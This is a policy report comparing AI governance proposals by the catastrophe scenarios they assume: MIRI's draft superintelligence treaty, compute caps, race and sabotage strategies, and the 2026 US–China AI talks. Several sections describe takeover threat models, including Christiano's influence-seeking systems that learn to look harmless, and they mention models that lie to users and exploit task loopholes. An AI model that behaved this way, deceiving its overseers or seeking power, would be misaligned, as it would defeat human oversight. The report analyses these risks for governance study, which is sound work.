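# How Expectations of AI Catastrophe Shape Governance Proposals

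## How a policy can rest on a scenario of catastrophe

AI governance is the body of laws, treaties, company policies and public programmes that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. A growing part of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, and the fear that they could cause a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic, a great-power war or worse. Governments, companies, research institutes and campaign groups propose very different remedies. Some want a treaty to stop the training of larger models. Others prefer safety tests before release, incident reports, stronger cyber defences, or stricter enforcement of existing laws.

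People who propose different AI policies disagree partly because they expect different disasters. A ban on training large models makes sense if the first serious failure is final, because avoiding it then justifies even large sacrifices. If failures are small and repairable, the same ban gives up the medicines, research and income that the models would have produced, to prevent harms that engineers, courts and insurers could have dealt with one at a time. *Advanced AI governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of the field's literature, treats such expectations as cruxes, meaning that people who differ on how AI will develop, who will build it and when governments can act will also differ on which interventions are appropriate.

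### The threat models

A threat model is an account of how a catastrophe would happen, including who or what would cause it, the steps involved, how fast it would unfold, and where someone could stop it. Five threat models recur in the debate.

In a *sudden takeover*, AI systems quickly seize decisive control over human affairs, leaving little chance to respond. The systems are usually superintelligent, meaning they greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, and misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers or users did not intend. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the mechanism as an unchecked feedback loop. A system acquires computing power to reach its goal, the extra power makes it better at acquiring more, and each cycle leaves outsiders less able to intervene. Many versions add recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design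 and build more capable successors, which then do the same.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The holder may be an AI or a government whose AI obeys it perfectly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a scenario in which the US government races to build advanced AI and establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide.

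In a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the name *gradual disempowerment* to a scenario in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any single seizure of power. Kasirzadeh describes a related scenario, accumulative risk, in which manipulation, cyberattacks and economic upheaval weaken society until some trigger makes it collapse. A disempowered society need not collapse, and it may be rich for a time.

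*Misuse* means that a person uses AI to cause harm. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, addressed the worst cases, which it called "critical harms." These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause $500 million in damage, according to *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank.

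Some people expect AI to behave as an *ordinary technology*. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect accidents, attacks, job losses in particular occupations and concentrated power, but they regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative danger. They argue that organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that takes orders absurdly literally fails early. In a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they grant that attackers can adopt AI faster than firms, because they can skip the long process by which a firm adopts new tools.

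### Christiano's slow and abrupt failures

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early account of the slow and abrupt patterns in *What failure looks like*, published in March 2019. He doubted the stock image of a malicious system that surprises its makers, and described these patterns as two other ways things could go wrong.

The slow pattern begins with the gap between what people can measure and what they want. Trial and error works well on any goal that people can measure quickly, and machine learning makes it far more powerful. But reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. As AI systems get better at hitting measurable targets, those targets become worse guides to what people wanted. For example, automated policing lowers the number of complaints by hiding its failures, and investors own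 shares in profitable companies while advisers persuade them that their choices still matter. People notice and fix such problems for a while, until the fixes become too complex for humans to understand. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, because people really are getting richer, and a state that slows down alone falls behind economically and militarily.

In the abrupt pattern, training searches through a huge number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because a good score is how it gets influence, and testers who reward a harmless appearance may only teach it to look harmless. Such a system stays useful until society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures,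 with no chance to correct course. Christiano was also doubtful about warning shots, which are harmful or alarming events, short of catastrophe, that reveal a danger in time for people to act. Society may not respond without one, and engineers who are good at suppressing small failures may prevent the medium-sized ones that would have served as warnings.

The two patterns can describe the same scenario, which can look gradual to someone asking when to intervene and sudden to someone asking how it ends. In the comments under the essay, Carl Shulman objected that its wording led readers to imagine a future in which no robot army ever takes control. Christiano conceded that the slow half was misleading in that sense. He said a takeover would probably follow soon after the slow phase, perhaps within about a year, and that the essay focused on that phase because it held the last moments when anyone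 could still act.

People who agree on the patterns can still disagree about policy. A later reply, *What failure looks like is not an existential risk*, argues that many AIs with different interests would resist an attempted takeover by any one of them. It still counts takeover as a risk but favours partial bans that apply when systems are put to use, after developers have built them.

### Five questions for every proposal

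The following questions make it possible to compare proposals whose authors use different vocabularies:

- How sudden is the harm?
- Who or what causes it?
- Would a usable warning come first, clear enough to persuade people and early enough to help them?
- Can people reverse the harm?
- At which point can someone stop it: when a developer trains a model, when the developer releases it, when somebody uses it, or in society at large?

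The table gives the answers that usually go with each threat model. Individual writers depart from them.

| Threat model | Speed | Cause | Usable warning | Reversible | Where to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Very fast | Misaligned AI | Doubtful | No | Training |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Slow build-up, abrupt end | A state, a company or an AI | Rivals may see the lead grow | Hardly | Training, and relations between states |
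| Gradual disempowerment | Years or longer | Many institutions, each adopting AI | Signs, but no agreed alarm | Less so with time | Use, and society at large |
| Misuse | Fast once an attack begins | Criminals, terrorists, states | Often, from smaller attacks | Depends on the attack | Release, use, and society at large |
| Ordinary technology | Mixed | Companies, governments, users | Yes, from incidents | Mostly | Use, and society at large |

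Politicians already disagree over the question of warnings. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) recounts how Newsom and several members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047, arguing that nobody had yet observed the harms it addressed. Waiting for observed harm is sensible if small harms come before large ones, but in Christiano's abrupt pattern they may not.

### A small example

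Phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up access, shows how the answers narrow the choice of policy instrument. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In its example, a developer builds a general-purpose model and users gain access to it. A criminal uses it to write to a company's staff, someone falls for the message, and the criminal reads confidential files. If the files come from an arms manufacturer, a foreign state may buy them and copy a weapon.

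Defenders have a chance to intervene at every step. The developer can train the model to refuse such requests, or control who can use it. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, teach employees to recognise fraud, require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files, and plant false documents on its servers to mislead a thief.

In answer to the five questions, the attack is quick but strikes one company, a human criminal causes it, and earlier attempts give plenty of warning. The company can restore its accounts, though it cannot take back a stolen design, and defenders can act at every step. Given these answers, a ban on training language models is hard to justify, because it would take a tool away from every honest user to prevent a crime that staff training and access controls can often block.

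Suppose an attacker wants help making a pathogen. Nobody can undo an epidemic, so remedies after the initial harm lose much of their value. Prevention has to come earlier, but it can still come after the model is trained. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and they would place controls at that stage, for instance by screening orders for synthetic biology products. Bernardi and colleagues add that restricting a model's knowledge of virology could hinder students and scientists who fight disease. The case for restricting the model itself therefore also depends on the premise that these later barriers will fail. People who expect a sudden AI takeover already accept that premise, because they think a superintelligent system, once it exists, would defeat whatever people put in its way.

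### Measuring training in FLOP

A rule that applies at the training stage needs a quantity that officials can check before a model is released, and regulators have increasingly chosen the amount of computation used to train it. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model through a vast series of arithmetic steps. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one such step, for example multiplying two decimal numbers. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a model.

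FLOP is the total number of operations a computation takes, and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which 53,000 such chips could perform in about a week. The largest training run known to the research institute Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

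Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it. More compute generally yields a more capable model, but it is less closely linked to danger. Heim and Koessler report that improvements after the main training run can have the same effect as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute, and better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026), so new models soon exceed any fixed threshold.

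Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using thresholds as a first filter that triggers notification and testing, and would generally use more precise measures to choose safeguards. A treaty that forbids training above a threshold depends far more on setting the threshold correctly, because no later test would correct a mistake.

### The usual pairing, and the cost of a wrong guess

Kasirzadeh recommends combining two kinds of AI governance in tiers, one for abrupt risks and one for accumulating risks. Kasirzadeh argues that abrupt risks call for central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, because a fast disaster requires unified oversight and a quick response. Accumulating risks call for many bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators track threats to the whole banking system. This pairing is similar to the common view that people who expect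 sudden takeover want bans and treaties, while people who expect gradual loss want incremental regulation. But Kasirzadeh's recommendation shows that someone can accept the pairing without having to choose one approach.

A policy designed for the wrong scenario can make matters worse. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that licences and limits on openly available models might help to contain a superintelligence, but would also leave a few organisations in control of powerful AI, which is one of the main dangers if AI is an ordinary technology. Open release encourages competition and gives defenders useful tools, but it could also make an uncontrollable system widely available. They prefer policies that are helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Someone who expects a sudden AI takeover can accept that test and still reject open release, because the harm it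 would do in that scenario would outweigh everything else.

Policy proposals also depend on beliefs about alignment, the task of making AI pursue the aims people intend. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* argues that the merits of a global moratorium depend on how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI arrives, and it favours cooperative development if alignment is easy and transformative AI is far off. Two people who fear the same AI takeover may therefore disagree about a moratorium because only one expects researchers to solve alignment in time.

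### Stated and inferred scenarios

Some papers state the scenario they assume. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from MIRI, says that the default path has a high likelihood of catastrophe, including human extinction. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) just as openly states a different kind of premise, that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation. When a paper doesn't state its scenario, readers have to infer it by asking what would have to be true for the proposal to work.

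Narayanan, Ji and colleagues use this method on five American proposals. They separate each into why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how, and then look for the conditions that must hold for the parts to work together. Four of the five, for example, depend on outside auditors who have the capacity and access to examine frontier systems. They leave out when to govern, because proposals rarely specify the order of their measures, but threat models differ most on timing. A duty to report serious incidents can prevent a catastrophe only if incidents come before it and leave officials time to act, so a proposal that relies on such a duty assumes there will be usable warnings.

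Inferring a scenario from a policy proposal can mislead. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues caution that people who leave an assumption out of a proposal do not necessarily disagree with it. A legislator who expects a sudden takeover may still vote for incident reports because nothing stronger would pass. One policy can also address several fears. A halt to the development of superintelligence would postpone mass unemployment and some kinds of misuse, so people who support a halt do not necessarily expect a takeover. The cases below therefore separate stated scenarios from inferred ones and label the inferred ones.

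### Rival explanations

A proposal may owe little to any scenario of catastrophe, and the obvious alternative explanation is commercial interest. OpenAI's 2023 account of its approach to frontier risk consisted entirely of steps the company would take. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have believed internal governance would do much to reduce catastrophic risk, or may have meant to set an example for other firms. A sceptic could add that companies tend to prefer rules they write themselves.

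Coalition politics also matters because people can back the same text out of different fears, or end up in opposing camps despite sharing a fear. Narayanan and Kapoor, who belong to the sceptical camp, say it came together in 2024, especially in the fight over SB 1047. They say the bill's opponents included both companies acting out of self-interest and scholars who thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority. Shared stories hold such camps together, and *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) examines how those stories influence governance priorities.

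Feasibility also shapes proposals. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that restrictions on AI companies appeal to people in Washington because the executive branch can impose them alone. Resilience, society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm, needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose such restrictions, so their account of the other side's motives calls for some caution. Their explanation is still plausible, and feasibility can also lead to modest proposals. An advocate who wants a treaty may ask for a transparency law instead because it can pass.

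For each case below, this report compares these explanations with the scenario as reasons for the proposal. The best evidence is a feature of the proposal that only one of them can explain. A company gives some reason to believe what it says about the danger when it asks for a rule that would burden its own business, but much less when the rule would burden only its smaller rivals.

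## A draft treaty to halt the path to superintelligence

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI published the full text of a draft agreement to stop the development of superintelligence in every country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, along with notes and precedents, mostly from arms control. The researchers think humanity would probably survive the wars, attacks and unemployment that AI might bring, but would not survive a misaligned AI able to take power permanently. They think only a halt can deal with that risk.

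### What the authors believe

The draft treaty starts from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. The draft depends on three beliefs: that present methods produce misaligned systems, that nobody could regain control of a superintelligence, and that no reliable sign marks the last safe moment.

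The case for misalignment begins with how developers make AI systems. Training sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the system a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues also point to easier problems that developers have not solved. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. This is good evidence that current training is unreliable, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence would seek power. Scher and colleagues say they do not fully defend their view of alignment in the paper.

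The belief that control would be impossible to regain follows partly from the draft's definition of superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The authors add that AI systems able to do AI research might produce a superintelligence within months or a few years, so they want the halt to begin before anyone builds such systems.

Developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a dangerous one. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. The comparison assumes that the danger exists, so it is persuasive to people who already believe that.

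Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify the draft treaty's halt, since governments demand strict precautions in the nuclear industry against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. A reader can therefore put the danger much lower than Yudkowsky and Soares do and still accept the conclusion. The argument depends on the failure being irreversible, but the takeover need not be sudden. One that took five years would justify the same halt if nobody could stop it once the system existed.

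### The coalition, the caps and the chips

The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which acts by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would run the monitoring, and either country could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, while a pact covering only the two countries might last a couple of years. The researchers expect the two powers together to draw or pressure nearly all other states into joining.

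The treaty depends on the belief that superintelligence would be misaligned. If nobody can control the system, even the winner of a race loses, so rivals have a reason to stop together. A government that expected its own superintelligence to obey would see the treaty as giving up a lead, which is why people who expect the leader to dominate tend to propose races or sabotage instead.

The draft then sorts new training runs by size:

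- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must submit their code, data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft prohibits training, though the Technical Body can exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

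The treaty would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. People could keep using these models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the upper cap by mid-2025. The upper cap is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and about a five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4. A training run at the upper cap would cost around a million dollars.

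Scher and colleagues set the compute threshold as low as 10²⁴ FLOP because they believe nobody would recognise the last safe moment to stop. They would rather limit what models can do, but testing a finished model is too late if the model itself is the danger. The threshold therefore has to prevent dangerous models from being trained by itself. MIRI admits that this is a gamble, because 10²⁴ FLOP might already be enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms that exist when the agreement takes effect.

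Because developers could evade the caps by training in secret, each country would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, and place it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. This looks practical because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them.

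Scher and colleagues argue against monitoring only new chips, which some people favor because new chips will soon outnumber old ones. They say the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share. This argument makes sense only if a single hidden project could cause an irreversible disaster. By contrast, nuclear arms control can tolerate a little cheating because a few concealed warheads would not end the world.

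At the declared facilities, inspectors would use cameras, measure electricity consumption and rerun a sample of the work that operators report. They could also require slow connections between chips. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, so slow connections would allow the use of existing models but block the training of new ones. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors could not verify. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would make their own checks, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

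The draft treaty assumes that inference on existing models is safe. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that those models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence just by being used. This premise will become outdated sooner than their others. Once AI systems can do much of the work of AI research, an inspector who only distinguishes training from use will miss an important route to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on inference would have to be more invasive, and give this as a reason not to wait.

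### How long a hidden cluster would take

The draft treaty allows clusters of up to 16 H100s to go unmonitored. Suppose someone secretly trains a model on a cluster of that size. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use a low-precision number format and reach half their theoretical speed. Each chip then performs about 990 trillion operations a second, and the whole cluster performs about 1.58 × 10¹⁶.

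Dividing the thresholds by that speed gives the time needed:

- 10²² FLOP takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 63 million seconds, or two years.

A small group could therefore reach the monitored band in a week but would need two years to reach the prohibited level. MIRI notes that a run that long would be unprecedented and that somebody might detect it.

The protection weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cluster that initially needs two years of training to reach a certain capability would later need much less time.

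| Years of progress | FLOP for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 730 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 243 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

Shortly after the fourth year, the run would drop below 10²² FLOP, and a developer could legally carry it out without telling anyone. The real decline may be steeper, since MIRI says more recent data show a much faster trend. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. Another such invention would shorten the two-year run to about 100 days, with little warning.

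Governments could respond by lowering the caps and the permitted cluster size every year. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which the authors consider wrong and perhaps impossible, so the draft restricts the research itself.

### The ban on research, and force against outsiders

The draft would let the Technical Body control or ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on training across scattered computers and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

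The paper estimates that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. It cites as precedents the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made whole categories of nuclear information secret from the moment of discovery, and a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defend it as necessary, because capability grows through both computation and algorithms, and limiting only one would let the other keep advancing. The argument is sound if the aim is to prevent superintelligence whatever the consequences. But this article would also be the hardest to enforce. A handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that intelligence agencies might miss them. The ban also has a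 drawback by the draft's own standards, since alignment researchers learn from studying capable models and would get no better ones, except under exemptions for safety evaluations.

Under the draft treaty, members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse them to everyone outside the coalition. If a non-member state still worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A single member could act without prior permission, and the Executive Council would review the action. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters first.

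More than any other provision, this one depends on the harm being irreversible, because an air strike to prevent harm that courts and engineers could later repair would be indefensible. The authors consider one superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war, and they cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. They make the threat explicit because they think a clear threat deters better. The comparison with Iran works less well for the two founding members, since a strike by either on the other would be an attack on a nuclear power. The authors also ask members not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression, which would be hard for a government to accept after an attack on its own data centre.

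### Why the authors reject milder plans

Scher and colleagues set out the assumptions that separate their plan from others by replying to objections. Several of the replies concern less demanding ways of handling the same danger.

The authors argue against continuing now and pausing later because nobody can say when "later" is, and because delay spreads chips more widely and gives governments time to build secret facilities. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they do not know how hard alignment is, so they want an agreement that could last for decades if necessary. Leaders could still end it sooner, so someone who thinks alignment needs only a few years of careful work could sign the same text.

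A third proposal, which some AI companies pursue, is to have AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones may already be too dangerous to trust. They allow that the plan might work if companies were much more cautious than they are today, but call it an irresponsible gamble. Much of the disagreement between people who want a full halt and people who want a slow, supervised advance is about whether there is a level of AI strong enough to help but weak enough to control.

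The authors also doubt that society can protect itself with better defences. They think it overwhelmingly likely that advanced AI will produce at least one catastrophic technology that is too hard to defend against, possibly a biological weapon. Kapoor and Narayanan would put their effort into those defences. The two sides disagree about whether every barrier after training will fail at least once, and the authors give plausible examples but don't demonstrate that it will.

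Even for people who fear takeover and expect extinction, other concerns shape the draft. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them would be safer, because a state that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others ample time to intervene. Scher and colleagues reject this option because they want to keep the benefits of existing AI and propose a plan that governments might accept.

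### Four objections

Scher and colleagues grant that a halt forgoes useful capabilities, gives up the American lead and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. They answer that people would keep today's models and specialised tools, and that racing towards superintelligence is worse. The strength of this answer depends on the scenario. If AI is an ordinary technology, decades without better general models would be a large sacrifice that prevented no extinction. If the danger is gradual disempowerment, the halt would help only in part. It would freeze the capabilities of general-purpose AI, but companies and governments could still replace people with the models they already have.

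A second worry is that the agreement could serve a dictator, since it centralises computing and tracks scientists. The authors reply that the present course is more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people with unrivalled power. They also suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their argument about the present course uses a different threat model, decisive strategic advantage, in which the AI obeys its owner. It gives people who fear a human dictator more than a rogue AI a reason to support the halt. Someone who expects neither danger would see only the new surveillance powers.

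Evasion is the most serious practical problem. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100. It concedes that the 16-chip limit probably cannot be monitored reliably. On the paper's assumptions, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the prohibited level in about 12 days. The result would not necessarily be dangerous, because the cap leaves a margin, but the two-year estimate applies only to people who obey the limit on cluster size.

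The draft treaty would use many overlapping checks, including sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and inspections at 24 hours' notice. But the Executive Council must approve each short-notice inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Verification between these two, the most important members, would then depend on national intelligence agencies, insiders willing to talk, and inspectors at the sites each side has declared.

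The last objection is that no government wants such an agreement. The authors agree that the political will does not exist, and describe a path in stages. The United States and China would first renounce certain uses of AI, such as first strikes with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids. Next they would open secure channels between officials and tell each other about their data centres and large training runs. Only then would they negotiate caps. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, adds that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or near miss, or through public pressure. The draft's case for acting now assumes that no reliable sign will show when to stop, yet one of the likelier routes to adoption is an event alarming enough to change leaders' minds. The two ideas are compatible if an early accident frightens governments without showing them how close the danger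 is.

### The US–China talks of 2026

Events in late 2026 provide a first test of that path, and neither Washington nor Beijing was seeking a halt. On September 14, ten days before President Xi Jinping met President Donald Trump at the White House, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). In China, calls for a slowdown also looked like an American attempt to stay ahead. Even so, Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that officials from the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue.

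The September summit led to written commitments from both governments, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name is weak evidence that the dialogue will focus on superintelligence. In *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Stan describes China's own account of the talks, which refers to jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI.

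Most of the evidence about the November summit in Shenzhen comes from what officials said afterwards. Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails", and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision AI makes and no autonomous AI in major military operations, as Faisal reported in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work.

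These steps resemble the opening stages of MIRI's path. The incident channel is close to the secure communications MIRI proposes, and a rule on military AI would mean giving up one use of the technology. The steps show that the two governments can agree on something about AI while competing over it. They are poor evidence that either government shares the beliefs behind the draft, because states that feared only accidents and misuse would also want an incident channel. Nothing the two governments have announced limits training, counts chips or lets in inspectors. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, as the draft would have members do to a country that refused to join.

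## Race, sabotage and pause proposals that expect the leader to dominate

MIRI's draft treaty calls for rivals to stop because nobody could control a superintelligence. Many strategists also fear a superintelligence that obeys the government that built it. If the first government to build one would gain a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals have to act before then. They can try to build one first, threaten to wreck any project that comes close, or agree that nobody will build one. People who expect the leader to dominate have proposed each of these policies.

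### How a lead in AI would become dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he defined it as technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describe it as a position so strong that even nuclear-armed adversaries could not mount significant resistance. A large economic lead alone is not enough, because a poorer state with nuclear submarines can still refuse orders.

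In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) trace how a lead in AI becomes dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They begin with the economy, where AI agents turn capital into labour, so a country with more chips in effect has more workers.

The next step is recursive self-improvement, which *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an "intelligence recursion". In its example, 10,000 copies of an AI work around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A rival that began the same process six months later would end that year five years behind, measured at the old pace.

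The leader then has its AI researchers develop weapons. A cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, or a new generation of drones, would let the leader subdue opponents without disabling their nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "subnuclear dominance". A "strategic monopoly" would require defeating those deterrents too, with systems such as sensors that reveal submarines, AI that locates mobile missile launchers, or defences that stop a retaliatory strike. The leader would have to design, build and deploy these systems before its rivals reacted, and much of the disagreement below is about whether it could.

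### A national project to win the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most or all human cognitive work, was plausible by 2027, and he expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence. He wanted a clear American lead over China, partly so that the US could slow down for safety at the critical moment without being overtaken. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later suggested a Manhattan Project for the same purpose.

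*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes how such a project, which MIRI opposes, might proceed. The government would tighten security at AI companies, restrict exports and take charge of development. It would then automate AI research and use the resulting superintelligence to shut down competing projects and perhaps force other states into an American-led order.

MIRI lists seven ways the plan could fail:

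- China could overtake the United States.
- Terrorists could obtain the technology.
- Rivals could go to war to stop the project.
- The project could run out of computing power, or current methods could stop working.
- The AI could be misaligned.
- The superintelligence could fail to overcome nuclear deterrence.
- American leaders could use it to seize power at home, or find the steps needed to secure the world politically impossible.

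The project has to avoid all seven. If they were independent and it had a 90% chance of avoiding each, it would still succeed less than half the time.

Supporters of racing can answer that a rival will build superintelligence anyway, so the alternative to racing is defeat. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that this reasoning, like the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Racing makes sense only to someone who rejects MIRI's view that even the winner would lose control, or who thinks domination by a rival would be nearly as bad as extinction.

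Wildeford and Delaney argue more modestly that the United States should keep the option of racing. It could protect its AI projects, hide their progress and threaten massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a world of mutual sabotage without clear rules. They add that it would preserve the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

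*Infinite Potential*, a report by the American research institute RAND on an exercise about AGI, offers some direct evidence that beliefs about dominance affect policy choices. Participants debated what would happen if China developed AGI first, and their views of the first-mover advantage influenced how seriously they considered measures that would speed up American AI but might make a crisis more dangerous. People may choose differently in office than in an exercise.

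### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect an American Manhattan Project to build superintelligence to provoke an attack. China could see the site by satellite, and would fear that the United States would either use a superintelligence to dominate it or lose control of one that could destroy everyone. They conclude that states will disable threatening projects before completion, and that knowing this will deter states from starting them. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

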